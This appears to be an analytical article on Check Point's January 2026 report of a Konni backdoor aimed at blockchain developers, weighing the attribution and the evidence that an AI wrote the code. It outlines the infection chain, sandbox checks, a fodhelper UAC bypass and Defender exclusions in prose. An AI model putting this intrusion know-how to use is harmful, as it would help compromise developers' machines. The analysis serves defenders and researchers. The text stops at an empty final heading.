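# The Konni group's apparently AI-written PowerShell backdoor (January 2026)

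## What did Check Point report, and who are Konni?

Konni is a North Korea-linked hacking group that has spied on South Korean diplomats, academics, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and officials since at least 2014. On 22 January 2026, researchers at Check Point, an Israeli security company, reported that the group was now targeting software developers who work with blockchains, the shared ledgers that cryptocurrencies run on. The attackers sent packages of what looked like project documents, and clicking one of the files installed a backdoor, a program that lets an attacker send commands to a computer without its owner's knowledge. According to Check Point Research's *KONNI Adopts AI to Generate PowerShell Backdoors* (2026), an AI system wrote the backdoor.

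The backdoor is a script in PowerShell, the scripting language built into Windows. Administrators use PowerShell to manage many machines at once. Attackers abuse it because it is already on the victim's computer, so they can run commands without installing their own tool. Konni's script reports to a command server, a computer the attackers control, and runs whatever PowerShell code the server sends back.

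The AI system would be a large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind ChatGPT, which produces text, including program code, in response to instructions. Check Point's researchers inferred the model's role from the script itself, which has unusually neat documentation and a comment telling its user where to fill in a value. They did not observe anyone giving a model instructions. They called the script "AI-generated" in one place, which means a model wrote the code largely by itself, and "AI-assisted" in another, which means a person wrote it with a model's help. In *AI-Powered North Korean Konni Malware Targets Developers*, a summary for a wider readership, Check Point said without qualification that AI in cyber attacks is "no longer experimental".

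### Konni and its many names

Microsoft defines nation-state actors as hackers who work on behalf of a state programme or at its direction, whether they are after secrets, money or revenge. Security companies don't have a list of such a group's members, but they can see malicious files, servers and targets. When enough of these repeatedly appear together, the companies name the pattern, which *Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, 2026) calls an intrusion set. Attribution, the judgement that a given group carried out an attack, then depends on how well the attack fits a known pattern.

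Konni was originally the name of a remote-access program and was later applied to a group. *North Korea-linked Konni APT used Google Find Hub to erase data* (Paganini, 2025) recounts that Cisco's security research team, Talos, discovered the program in 2017, after attackers had been using it undetected since 2014. The phrase "since at least 2014" in descriptions of the group probably comes from that discovery. The group usually relies on spear-phishing, sending a message written for a particular recipient with an infected document on Korean politics or diplomacy attached.

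Other companies have their own names for Konni. The Hacker News (2025) lists Earth Imp, Opal Sleet, Osmium, TA406 and Vedalia. Check Point's researchers use none of these, but Microsoft's public list of hacking groups includes Konni among the names others use for Opal Sleet and gives Osmium as its old name. Microsoft names groups after weather and uses "Sleet" for North Korea.

Sources disagree on whether Konni is separate from two larger North Korean groups, Kimsuky and APT37. Paganini gives Kimsuky as another name for Konni. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware, lists the Konni program under APT37. According to the South Korean security company Genians, South Korea's Financial Security Institute treated all three as separate groups in a December 2025 comparison of their malware.

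The names for these groups overlap even in Microsoft's own list. Microsoft lists Opal Sleet separately from Kimsuky, which it calls Emerald Sleet, but gives "Velvet Chollima", a name used outside Microsoft, for both and for a third group, Ruby Sleet. It also lists APT43 as another name for Opal Sleet, while Google Cloud uses APT43 to mean Kimsuky.

Part of the reason is that the groups overlap. According to a Genians text in ThreatBeat's *State-sponsored remote wipe tactics targeting android devices*, Konni shares targets and infrastructure with both Kimsuky and APT37, so some researchers treat them as one. North Korea also keeps reorganising the units behind these labels. Clifford and colleagues report that some specialists now regard Kimsuky as a "mega-cluster" with several branches, including TA406. On that view, Konni is part of Kimsuky, and companies differ in whether they track the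 branch separately or the cluster as a whole.

Classifying Konni under APT37 is harder to reconcile. Google Cloud placed Kimsuky under North Korea's military intelligence bureau and APT37 under its Ministry of State Security, the secret police, so a company that assigns Konni to one of these groups is also making a claim about which agency directs it. Anyone counting the North Korean groups that use AI could also count the same hackers twice, once as Konni and once as Kimsuky. None of these sources disputes the link to North Korea.

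### The bait, and why developers

The documents in the 2026 campaign imitated the paperwork of a software project, usually a blockchain or cryptocurrency product. They described an architecture, technologies and a development timeline, and some included a budget and delivery milestones. The PDF arrived in a ZIP archive with a Windows shortcut that started the infection. Check Point traced the archive to a link on the chat service Discord but could not tell how the link reached its recipients.

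The bait is well chosen because developers looking for work routinely receive specifications from strangers and have to open them to decide whether to take the job. A diplomat, by comparison, might wonder why a stranger has sent an essay on the Korean Peninsula.

A developer's computer is also a more valuable target than most. Besides the personal files and passwords found on an ordinary user's machine, it may hold a product's source code, logins for the cloud servers the product runs on, and API credentials, the keys one program uses to identify itself to another. A blockchain developer's computer may also give access to cryptocurrency wallets, and anyone who has a wallet's secret key can move the money. Check Point adds that one compromised developer can expose several projects and services at once. Clifford and colleagues cite the 2025 theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange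 Bybit as an example of how North Korea finances itself, though Konni did not carry out that theft.

Theft is still an inference. Check Point's researchers used the content of the documents to infer who was meant to open them, and then what those people might have on their machines. The reasoning is sound enough, but the researchers did not describe any stolen cryptocurrency.

### How much of the shift is new?

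Check Point presented the campaign as a change in where Konni's targets were as well as in their profession, with activity in Japan, Australia and India. The evidence for the locations is thin. It consists of several of the campaign's files that submitters associated with those countries uploaded to VirusTotal, a public website where anyone can have a suspicious file scanned by dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal keeps some information about where each submission comes from.

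An uploader is not necessarily a victim. It may be a recipient who grew suspicious and never clicked, or equally a security firm examining a client's mail, a researcher who got the file from a colleague abroad, or an automated system that forwards everything it does not recognise. Check Point does not break the uploads down by country, but the numbers were probably small, since its published list of indicators, the digital fingerprints that let defenders recognise the files, has five ZIP archives and seven shortcuts. It names no victims.

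Check Point Research's wording is also more confident in its summaries than in the body of the report. In the body, it wrote that the uploads pointed to "a potential geographic expansion". In the key findings, it described the campaign as "indicating broader targeting across the APAC region" (Asia-Pacific), and the company's summary called it part of "a clear shift". The uploads support only the first wording.

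Konni had operated outside South Korea before. Genians found that it had targeted Russia's foreign ministry and the Russian embassy in Indonesia since at least 2021, according to The Record's *Kimsuky-linked hackers use similar tactics to attack Russia and South Korea*. A Russian-language report, *Konni атакует Украину через документы о мирных переговорах* (Antipov, 2026), notes that Konni attacked Ukraine in 2025 using politically topical bait and much the same kinds of file.

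Japan may not be a new target for Konni. A profile by the security company Brandefense (2026) lists it among the group's secondary targets, along with Russia and Southeast Asia, but the profile was published in March, after Check Point's report, and may draw on it. There is an older precedent if Konni is counted as part of APT37, since Malpedia dates APT37's expansion into Japan to 2017. Australia and India are therefore more likely to be new targets, if the uploaders there were targets at all.

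Check Point's researchers acknowledged signs of earlier financially motivated and crypto-related targeting by Konni, but said such targets are more typical of other North Korean groups. This fits Clifford and colleagues' finding that almost all of the country's hacking units run some money-making operations, and that the units that mainly spy probably use the money to fund themselves.

The recipients' line of work does appear new. Konni previously wrote lures for people who read about politics, but these were for people who read technical specifications, apparently to gain a foothold in their working environment. This is a real change in method, because writing convincing project documents takes different knowledge from writing a convincing essay on inter-Korean relations. The evidence for the change is the lures themselves, which the researchers had, so the finding would hold even if security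 analysts had made every upload from Japan, Australia and India.

### What else Konni was doing

The developer campaign was running by October 2025, when samples of an earlier version appeared on VirusTotal. Konni continued its older operations at the same time.

Genians' *State-Sponsored Remote Wipe Tactics Targeting Android Devices* (November 2025) describes an operation in which attackers posed as psychological counsellors and North Korean human rights activists. They spread malware disguised as stress-relief programs over KakaoTalk, a South Korean messaging service. They then used Find Hub, Google's service for locating lost phones, to remotely reset victims' Android phones and erase their data. Genians later suggested that the group wanted either to keep control of the devices or to destroy evidence.

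In January 2026, the same month as Check Point's report, Genians described another Konni campaign, Operation Poseidon, in which emails impersonated South Korean financial institutions and North Korean human rights organisations. The links began with the address of a genuine Google advertising service, so that mail filters would check a trusted address, but they redirected the reader to a hacked website that hosted the malware. The attackers also padded the emails with invisible, meaningless English sentences, apparently to confuse filters that judge a message by its text. The name Poseidon is the hackers' own and comes from a file path they left in their code, where it appears in a folder called "Attack Weapon".

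Poseidon and the developer campaign both relied on a Windows shortcut inside a ZIP archive, but they installed different malware. Poseidon installed EndRAT, a remote-access program written in AutoIt, a Windows scripting language. Genians took version numbers such as "client3.3.14" as a sign that somebody was maintaining EndRAT over time. Konni was therefore using at least two sets of tools that winter, and Check Point's claim about AI concerns only the PowerShell backdoor.

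Genians' next case, in March 2026, also involved EndRAT. The Asia Business Daily covered it in *Preparing a North Korea Documentary, Please Review*, a headline taken from the bait. The hackers began with an email appointing the recipient as a lecturer on North Korean human rights. They stayed in the victim's computer for a long time, copying documents, and then used the victim's open KakaoTalk session to send infected files to selected contacts from the friend list.

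In September the target was Ukraine again. The American company SOCRadar reported on a campaign it called Operation Conflict Compass. *North Korean cybercriminals target Ukraine-focused groups with new malware* (Reddy, 2026) describes the campaign as an apparent attempt to gather strategic intelligence on the war with Russia. The bait included the CV of a Ukrainian social researcher and a paper on how the war might end. Antipov says that a shortcut posing as a PDF installed a new backdoor, VelvetCake, which has few functions of its own and fetches PowerShell modules from its command server as the operators need them.

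This record is hard to reconcile with Check Point's summary that Konni was pursuing developers "instead of" political and diplomatic targets in South Korea. Activists, human rights lecturers and Ukraine specialists are the people Konni has always spied on. The group seems to have added the developer campaign to its espionage as a sideline, perhaps a lucrative one.

Even that conclusion depends on the attributions being right, and they vary in strength. SOCRadar linked Conflict Compass to Konni with only medium confidence. Three weeks later, Genians reported a campaign that used fake conference invitations and research requests to target Ukrainian experts in diplomacy and security (Antoniuk, 2026, *North Korean hackers target Ukrainian experts for possible intelligence on Russia's war*). The targets were much the same, but Genians attributed that campaign to Kimsuky.

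## How does the attack work, and what ties it to Konni?

### From the archive to the backdoor

The infection starts with the ZIP archive from Discord. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the archive was on Discord's content delivery network, the servers that store users' attachments, so the victim could have received the link by email or through a job site as easily as in a chat. ThaiCERT's *Konni Hacker Group Escalates Attacks, Uses AI to Develop Malware Targeting Developers* (2026), a warning from Thailand's computer emergency team, says the attack begins with phishing emails, but the Check Point report it summarises doesn't support that.

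The PDF in the archive is a decoy, and the shortcut carries out the attack. A Windows shortcut normally opens a program or document stored somewhere else, but it can also pass commands to the program it opens. This one starts PowerShell. The attackers also hid a Word document and a CAB archive, a compressed format that Windows can unpack without extra software, inside the shortcut itself. They scrambled both files with a very simple cipher, which an analyst could undo quickly but which makes the contents harder for security software to recognise.

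When the victim clicks the shortcut, the Word document opens, so the click appears to have worked normally. In the background, the shortcut unpacks the CAB archive, which holds the PowerShell backdoor, two batch scripts (lists of Windows commands) and a small helper program that the backdoor uses later. The shortcut then runs the first batch script.

That script keeps the backdoor running. It moves the files into a new folder and creates a scheduled task, a standard Windows feature for running programs at set times. The task runs every hour, so restarting the computer does not get rid of the backdoor, and its name makes it look like part of OneDrive, Microsoft's file-storage service. The backdoor stays encrypted on the disk, and the task decrypts it only in memory, where an ordinary scan of files won't find it. The batch script then deletes itself, which leaves less evidence for investigators.

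The backdoor is hard to read even after decryption because the attackers obfuscated it, replacing each letter with a small sum that gives the letter's code number. The words appear only when the script runs and does the arithmetic.

### What the backdoor does

The backdoor first checks whether somebody is studying it. Analysts run suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that often has modest hardware and nobody at the keyboard. Check Point Research found that the backdoor requires minimum hardware, waits for mouse movement and a certain number of clicks, and looks for analysis tools such as Wireshark, which records network traffic. It stops if a check fails, and it keeps looking for analysis tools as long as it runs.

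The backdoor then makes sure that no other copy is running, which stops copies from accumulating when a task starts it every hour. It also calculates an identifier for the machine from the motherboard's serial number and a second built-in identifier, and adds a label for the campaign. These let the operators recognise a computer when it reports again and tell which campaign it came from.

The backdoor's next step depends on its privileges. If it has only an ordinary user's privileges, it tries to get more. Windows normally shows a User Account Control (UAC) prompt before a program can act as an administrator. The backdoor avoids the prompt by abusing fodhelper, a Windows program that can gain administrator rights without one. It uses fodhelper to start the helper program, which switches off the prompts for administrators.

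With administrator privileges, the backdoor deletes the helper and sets Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, to ignore the part of the disk that holds the backdoor's files. It then runs the second batch script, which replaces the hourly task with one that has higher privileges.

If the backdoor has the privileges of Windows itself, the highest of the three levels, it installs SimpleHelp, a legitimate tool that support staff use to control computers remotely. SimpleHelp gives the attackers a live session on the machine and a second way in if somebody removes the backdoor. Check Point's researchers do not explain how the backdoor gets from administrator to the highest level, though the replacement task may run at that level.

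The backdoor contacts the command server at irregular intervals and sends the machine's identifier and network address, the username and the privilege level. If the server returns PowerShell code, the backdoor runs it in the background. The researchers describe no built-in function for stealing passwords or cryptocurrency, so an operator who wanted to steal either would have to send code to do so or use SimpleHelp.

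Most of these methods are old. MITRE's *Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of hacking techniques kept by an American non-profit, covers the mouse and click checks and lists an unrelated group, Darkhotel, as a user of similar ones. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* lists many groups and programs that use scheduled tasks. Disguising a task or service as a legitimate one is also common, and MITRE's *Masquerading* records it for both Kimsuky and the older Konni remote-access program.

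The fodhelper method has been public since May 2017, according to Rapid7's *Windows UAC Protection Bypass (Via FodHelper Registry Key)*, a ready-made module for using it. The backdoor uses the same invented label as the public training notes *UAC Bypassing*. Any label would have worked, so the code probably derives from teaching material of this kind. MITRE's *Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism* shows that the older Konni program got past the UAC prompt in other ways, so the fodhelper method gives no reason to suspect Konni in particular.

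### The browser test on the command server

The command server uses a test that looks more sophisticated than it is. Before accepting a request, the server sends a small puzzle that a web browser solves automatically, using a script and AES, a common encryption method. The solution goes into a cookie, a piece of data that the browser returns with later requests. The backdoor is not a browser, so it contains its own code for solving the puzzle. Check Point described the test as protecting the server, and The Hacker News wrote that it "safeguarded" the server, which makes the test sound like the attackers' own defence.

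The JavaScript check is almost certainly the web host's standard filter. *Why isn't API access working on my website?*, a help page from the free web host InfinityFree, explains that all its free accounts must have a check that requires JavaScript and cookies. In *Bingbot Unable to Crawl My MediaWiki Site Due to JavaScript Redirect*, the owner of an ordinary wiki posted the check's code. It uses AES and sets a cookie with the same name as the one in Check Point's report. Another customer posted nearly identical code in *Strange HTML Response with AES Script When Calling My PHP API*, and the host confirmed that its security system was responsible.

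Two of the six domain names in Check Point's list of indicators also have the same endings as these customers' sites. The endings of two more belong to InfinityFree, according to *kesug.com* and *42web.io*, profiles from URLert, a service that checks web domains.

The attackers probably added the extra code to get past InfinityFree's filter, which blocks automated programs and would otherwise have blocked their own backdoor. The filter may also keep out some of the researchers' scanners, but every free account comes with that benefit. A free account is also easy to abandon and reveals very little about who opened it.

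### The October 2025 version

Samples uploaded to VirusTotal in October 2025 show an earlier version of this design. It began with a PowerShell script, obfuscated with the same arithmetic, that downloaded the other components from the attackers' server. This version had more components than the later one, each with a narrow task. A launcher, start.vbs, ran a batch script, simi.bat, which set up the folder, moved the files and ran a program named OneDriveUpdater. That program downloaded and started SimpleHelp. Another script, schedule1.bat, created the scheduled task for the backdoor.

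The later chain uses a single batch script for setup and carries its components inside the shortcut, so it doesn't need to download them one by one. Separate downloads would give a network monitor several chances to detect the attack.

The later batch script still tries to start OneDriveUpdater, although the package no longer includes that program. The call makes sense only as a leftover from the October version, so somebody must have adapted the old chain instead of writing a new one. Both versions also use the same helper program to deal with the UAC prompts. The attackers may have dropped OneDriveUpdater because the backdoor now installs SimpleHelp itself.

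### What ties the campaign to Konni

This connection between the two versions matters because much of the evidence linking the attack to Konni comes from the older one. Check Point's researchers had seen start.vbs launch simi.bat in previous Konni activity, and they printed the start.vbs from October 2025 beside one from a December 2024 attack to show the resemblance. In the later chain they describe, the attackers gave the scripts random names, so the earlier script names link that chain to Konni only through its connection to the older version.

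The shortcut ties the attack to Konni more directly. According to Check Point Research, its structure and the way it runs closely match those of shortcuts that earlier reports attributed to Konni. The general design is at least three years old. Antiy CERT's *Konni Organization Suspected of Conducting Attack Activities Targeting South Korean Companies* (2023) describes a shortcut, disguised as a Korean tax document, that contained a decoy and an archive. Opening it displayed the decoy, unpacked the archive and ran start.vbs, which launched a series of batch scripts.

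However, Antiy, a Chinese security company, only suspected Konni, and its reasons were similar to Check Point's. The bait suited Konni's usual targets, and the scripts resembled those in older reports. When companies attribute each new attack by comparing it with the last, an early mistake can carry through the series, and attacks that really are similar may all be attributed to the wrong group.

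The lure Avinash_CV.lnk may be an old file rather than a new one with a reused name. Check Point reported that the name of one shortcut overlapped with that of a file already linked to Konni. *MDP Report*, an automated analysis by the security company Group-IB, covers a shortcut called avinash_cv.lnk that has the same digital fingerprint as the last shortcut on Check Point's list. In practice, no two different files share a fingerprint. The shortcut's internal timestamps are from 12 December 2024.

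Attackers can forge such timestamps, but the date matches that of the older attack Check Point used for comparison. The file on the list is therefore probably a leftover from 2024, and it may be the file that earlier reports had linked to Konni. If so, the names match because Check Point grouped an old Konni file with the new ones, not because anyone reused a name. The case for grouping them would again rest on how similar the shortcuts are. Group-IB's sandbox recorded the file starting PowerShell, opening an office document and unpacking data with built-in Windows tools, which is consistent with that similarity. The sandbox page does not name any group.

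Any programmer might name a script start.vbs, but simi.bat is a more distinctive name, and the two together, with similar code, are unlikely to be a coincidence. However, the reused scripts are plain text, so anyone who obtains a sample can copy them. An outsider could have done so to save work or to pass for Konni, though nothing in the published evidence suggests this.

Sharing among North Korea's overlapping groups is a more serious possibility. TrendAI's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), from a business unit of the security company Trend Micro, suggests that separate cells may be independently using the same malware kit and have to fund themselves. If so, the scripts are good evidence that the toolkit is North Korean but weaker evidence of which team used it. A cell with Konni's tools and a need for money would also explain why the attackers began targeting blockchain developers.

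The case for Konni would be stronger if this attack shared servers with the group's earlier ones, but Check Point's researchers cite no such overlap. Nor do they report finding the remote-access program that gave the group its name. In *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, Lee, Kakara and Hacquebord (2026) attributed attacks on South Korean targets and on Russia's foreign ministry to Konni, even though the attackers behaved somewhat differently in each. They relied on common features in the command servers' domains and in the kinds of information collected. Even with such evidence, the boundary with Kimsuky would be blurred, since Lee and colleagues describe that group using ZIP archives, shortcuts and PowerShell in much the same way.

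No other company appears to have confirmed or disputed the attribution with its own evidence. The Hacker News and ThaiCERT repeat Check Point's finding, and TrendAI's chapter on North Korea, which covers January to June 2026, does not mention the campaign. Konni is still the best-supported candidate, because the resemblances extend to the shortcut, the scripts and the order in which they run, but the attribution depends on one company's comparison of files.

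## How strong is the evidence that an AI wrote the backdoor?

### The three signs

The evidence comes from parts of the script that do not affect how it runs, such as comments, which programmers write for human readers. Check Point Research found that the backdoor opened with a plain-English comment describing a "UUID-based project" that runs one copy at a time and sends information about the computer every 13 minutes. The code below it was divided into clear sections, each with one job. The researchers considered this much documentation unusual in a PowerShell backdoor, whether from state hackers or ordinary criminals.

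The other sign is a comment that reads "your permanent project UUID", with an arrow pointing at a value in the code. A UUID, or universally unique identifier, is a 128-bit number used as a label. Programs can generate UUIDs at random because there are so many possible values that two will practically never match. The backdoor uses this one to check whether other copies of itself are running.

The word "your" makes the comment read like a model's instruction to its user. A programmer writing a private script has no reason to address anyone. A model that writes a script on request doesn't have the values the user wants, so it often fills in an example and adds a note about what belongs there. A user in a hurry may leave the note in place, whether or not they change the value. All the samples the researchers analysed contain the same UUID, so they probably descend from one script, in which case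 finding the comment in ten of them would be no better evidence than finding it in one.

The opening description does not match the finished backdoor very well. It leaves out the attempts to gain administrator rights, the changes to Microsoft Defender and the ability to run commands from the server. It also gives a fixed interval of 13 minutes, but the researchers found that the backdoor requests commands at random intervals. A model may have written a smaller, harmless-looking script for reporting system information, a request it would probably not have refused, and the attackers may have added the rest. The description may also be incomplete. If the attackers built on a smaller script, "AI-assisted" would be a better term for the backdoor than "AI-generated".

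### What Check Point claimed and what it left out

Check Point Research conceded that clean structure and comments alone are not enough to attribute code to an AI, and called the UUID comment "a far more telling indicator". The claim therefore depends mainly on that four-word comment. The researchers also noted that such comments are common in "AI-produced scripts and tutorials", which weakens the evidence if those tutorials include ones written by people.

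Check Point's wording is more cautious in its technical discussion than in its summary and blog. The technical discussion begins with signs of "AI-assisted development", and the conclusion refers to the "apparent use" of an AI-written backdoor. The key findings at the top of the report call the backdoor "AI-generated" without qualification. Check Point's blog said that AI in cyber attacks "is operational" and that the campaign demonstrated how AI is "accelerating malware development and deployment". In the press, heise's *North Korean cybercriminals are using an AI-generated PowerShell backdoor* makes the unqualified claim in its headline but includes the researchers' caveat in its text.

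Nothing published supports the claim about speed. To show that AI sped up the work, the company would need to know how long the backdoor took to write and how long it would have taken without AI, and it gives neither figure. It also doesn't name a model, show any prompts the attackers wrote, or cite records from an AI company showing that Konni had an account.

Check Point Research called the use of AI "a notable shift" in how Konni develops its tools, but it did not compare the backdoor's style with that of any earlier Konni program. A comparison with the October 2025 version would have helped. The researchers don't mention whether that version's PowerShell backdoor had a similar description or comment. If it did, the AI's involvement would go back at least to October. If the older code was untidy and the newer code neat, the contrast would suggest that Konni had changed how it writes code.

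### Other ways the comment could have got there

Konni may have copied the code from a tutorial or a public repository. Tutorial writers, like AI models, address a reader and mark the values that the reader should change, and the label in the backdoor's fodhelper code matches public training notes. But models learn from such notes too, so the label could have reached the script through a model. The comment asking for a "permanent project UUID" would be odd in a general tutorial, because the UUID belongs to this particular design. Searching public code for the exact comment would help test whether Konni copied it, but the researchers don't mention doing so.

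A tidy human author could have written the description and the neat sections. The comment is harder to explain this way, but if one member of the group writes tools and others run the campaigns, the author might well leave notes for colleagues. Somebody does have to change one value in the backdoor, the campaign label, for each campaign. However, the comment marks the project's UUID, which stayed the same in every sample, so a colleague would not have needed to change it.

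Alternatively, a person may have written the backdoor and then asked a model to tidy it up. The model could have added the description, the sections and the comment to code that already worked. Software has trouble detecting this kind of mixture. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on human-written code that a model had rewritten or completed, and the best detector classed 58% of it as entirely AI-generated. Check Point has published nothing that rules out this explanation for Konni's backdoor.

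The least likely explanation is that someone planted the comment to mislead analysts. Flores, Huq and colleagues found in *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* that people can use AI to turn published security reports into malware that imitates a known group, so it is fairly easy to leave false evidence of who made an attack tool. But a comment suggesting that AI wrote the code does not implicate any particular culprit, and it is hard to see what Konni would gain from planting one. Someone who wanted analysts to notice the comment would also be unlikely to hide it under encryption and obfuscation, though analysts routinely undo both.

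Of the remaining explanations, only copying from a tutorial and a tidy human author leave no role for AI, and neither explains the comment as naturally as a model does. Some AI assistance is therefore more likely than not. The evidence that a model wrote most of the backdoor is much weaker, because a model that only tidied the code could have left the same signs.

### How much can one comment prove?

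The strength of the evidence depends on how often placeholder comments appear in code that people wrote without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst has 400 malicious scripts, and that a model wrote 100 of them and people wrote 300. Before the analyst looks at any comments, the chance that a given script is AI-written is 25%. Suppose also that 40 of the 100 AI-written scripts contain a placeholder comment.

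If the comment is 20 times as likely in AI-written code, 2% of the human scripts, or 6, also contain it. A model then wrote 40 of the 46 scripts with the comment, or about 87%. If the comment is only 3 times as likely in AI-written code, about 13% of the human scripts, or 40, contain it, and the chance that a model wrote a script with the comment falls to 50%. In general, finding the comment multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 3 become 20 to 3 in the first case and 3 to 3 in the second.

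The starting chance matters as well. These figures are also illustrative:

| Chance of AI authorship before seeing the comment | If the comment is 3 times likelier in AI code | If it is 20 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 69% |
| 25% | 50% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many North Korean hackers were using AI in the winter of 2025–26. Anyone who assumes that most of them were will find even a weak sign convincing, but mainly because of that assumption. The likelihood ratios for the three signs also can't be multiplied together, because the signs aren't independent. A model that writes descriptions also tends to write neat sections and helpful comments, and so does a careful person.

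Finding the real ratio would require counting placeholder comments in PowerShell scripts of known origin. Pianese, Orbinato and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware*, assembled 817 real malicious scripts without obfuscation, which could be a starting point. The scripts that predate ChatGPT would show how often human authors leave such comments, provided that removing the obfuscation did not also remove the comments. Asking several current models for similar scripts would show how often AI leaves them.

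Pianese and colleagues, who were studying a different question, trained small models to write PowerShell malware from descriptions, ran the scripts in a sandbox and recorded which detection rules they triggered. In 48.4% of cases, the AI-written script triggered exactly the same rules as the real malware it was meant to reproduce. An analyst therefore can't expect to tell from the backdoor's behaviour who or what wrote it.

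Larger collections of suspected AI malware don't give the ratio either. The security company Arctic Wolf gathered 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026, but it found them with rules that look for tutorial-style comments, numbered steps, emoji and similar signs. Because the files were selected for having those signs, the collection can't show how often people produce them without AI.

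The closest parallel to the Konni comment has the same problem. McAfee's *New Research* describes criminals who were spreading malware in January 2026 disguised as game modifications, drivers and other software. One comment in their scripts referred to downloading a file from "your GitHub URL" (GitHub is a website where programmers share code). McAfee took the comment as a sign of AI-generated code, but cautioned that this did not prove AI had made every part of the campaign. Such comments therefore turn up in unrelated malware, but McAfee, like Check Point, inferred the use of AI from the comment, so neither case can confirm that the inference is reliable.

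### What tests of AI detectors have found

Researchers have measured how well software can recognise AI-written code, but not in cases like this one. Many of the results come from a contest, SemEval-2026 Task 13. Its organisers supplied 500,000 labelled training samples in three languages. All the samples were solutions to algorithmic problems, and 91% were in Python. The organisers tested the detectors on other languages as well, and on code from research and commercial software. The usual measure was macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to human-written and AI-written code.

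Detectors that scored almost perfectly on familiar code did much worse on unfamiliar code. The detector in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Chauhan and Nur, 2026) fell from 0.993 to 0.845. The entry in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) placed sixth of 81 teams with a score of only 0.737. The detector in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (G, M and colleagues, 2026) fell from 0.99 to 0.35, and barely more than one in five of the samples it flagged as AI-written actually were.

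On unfamiliar code, Chauhan and Nur's detector caught about 94% of the AI-written samples but also flagged 24% of the human-written ones. A positive result was therefore about four times as likely for AI-written code as for human-written code. In the worked example, such a result would raise the chance that an AI wrote the code from 25% to only 57%.

Comments were a useful but not decisive clue. In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) tried about 30 features of the code and kept two: the share of lines that were comments and the share of words in the comments that were verbs. Their complete system, which added a few simple rules, scored only 0.67.

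One of those rules gives more support to Check Point's conclusion. It flagged any sample in which more than 30% of the lines looked like ordinary prose. It caught only about 10% of the AI-written training samples but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of the human-written ones, so the sign was about 100 times as common in the AI-written samples. A sign can be strong evidence even if most AI-written code lacks it, and the UUID comment might be such a sign. However, Yotkova and colleagues measured these rates on the same data they had used to choose the rule, and nobody has measured the equivalent rates for placeholder comments in malware.

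Orel and colleagues ran a broader test of detectors, using 2 million samples from people and 77 models in nine languages. The average score was 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of code, 0.42 when only the language was new, and about 0.2 when the kind of code was new. They explain that habits differ between kinds of code. For example, research code often has long explanatory comments, while solutions to programming puzzles have few. Every detector mistook some of the same human-written samples for AI, but no AI-written sample fooled them all. Detectors are thus known to mistake unusual human code for AI-generated code, and they could do the same with well-documented malware, which is unusual.

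Other researchers have had more success identifying which model wrote a piece of code. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, identified the right model among five for 95.4% of C programs. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, reached 95.8% accuracy among five related models for JavaScript. When they obfuscated the programs and then partly reversed the obfuscation, their best detector was still right about 90% of the time with five models and 80% with twenty.

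Those results suggest that a model's habits could survive the kind of treatment Konni gave its script. But Tihanyi and colleagues' detectors could choose only among models, so they would attribute even human-written code to a model. The programs in that study were ordinary web software. None of these authorship studies tested malware or PowerShell, so their scores can't be applied directly to the Konni script.

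### VoidLink, a better-documented case

On 20 January 2026, two days before its Konni report, Check Point Research published a case with far better evidence of AI authorship. *VoidLink* (2026) describes a large malware framework for attacking cloud systems. The framework's developer had left a server folder open to the public, and the researchers found working files there alongside the source code.

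The VoidLink files mentioned TRAE SOLO, an AI assistant built into a programming tool, and preserved parts of the developer's instructions to it. They also included dated, apparently AI-written plans for three teams of programmers, and detailed coding rules, which the source code followed closely. The plans covered up to 30 weeks of work, but a test record from 4 December 2025, about a week after the project began, showed a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code. When the researchers gave the plans to the same programming tool, it produced code that resembled VoidLink's.

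The researchers did not have the full conversation, did not identify the model behind the assistant, and thought the developer had supplied some existing code at the start. They could still show what the developer had asked for, when the work happened, and that an AI could do it. In the Konni case, they had only the finished script.

VoidLink also shows that the look of code may reveal little about how it was written. Check Point Research at first thought that the framework came from a larger development effort, and changed its mind only after finding the files. It said that it almost never gets such a view of a developer's work, and asked how many other AI-built programs had left no traces. Konni's comment is a very small trace of this kind.

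### Critics of AI malware claims

Security researchers have complained about exaggerated claims of this sort. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* criticises companies for rushing to present narrow demonstrations and minor incidents as the first AI attacks. In *AI malware*, Scholes (2026) interviewed Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware attack in 2017. Hutchins's most striking example of exaggeration was a research paper that described WannaCry as AI-powered, although the attack happened five years before ChatGPT appeared. The publishers eventually withdrew the paper, but others had already cited it.

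Hutchins accepts that attackers write malware with AI. He told Scholes that he had identified which model wrote one state group's code from its style, partly because the comments were full of emoji. That supports the idea that an analyst can recognise AI-written code, but the article doesn't name the group or the model, so readers can't check the claim. Check Point does not report any emoji in the Konni script.

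Hutchins's objections apply more to Check Point's blog, which warned that AI-assisted malware can change quickly and evade signature-based detection (searching for known pieces of code). He said in reply to similar claims that malware could rewrite itself long before AI, and that security companies had responded by watching what programs do. Arctic Wolf's finding that signature-based antivirus programs at first missed 39% of its suspected AI-assisted files gives the warning some support. But Arctic Wolf did not compare these files with new human-written malware, which such programs may miss just as often.

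*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, questions how much of this malware reaches people's computers. Of 405 samples with some connection to AI, only 12 had appeared on customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or ordinary malware using an AI product's name. However, the customer records ended in June 2025, before the developer campaign, and Konni's backdoor was part of a real operation. None of these critics discusses the Konni report, and Check Point does not appear to have answered them.

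## What does the case show about how states use AI for hacking?

### An ordinary tool in a familiar attack

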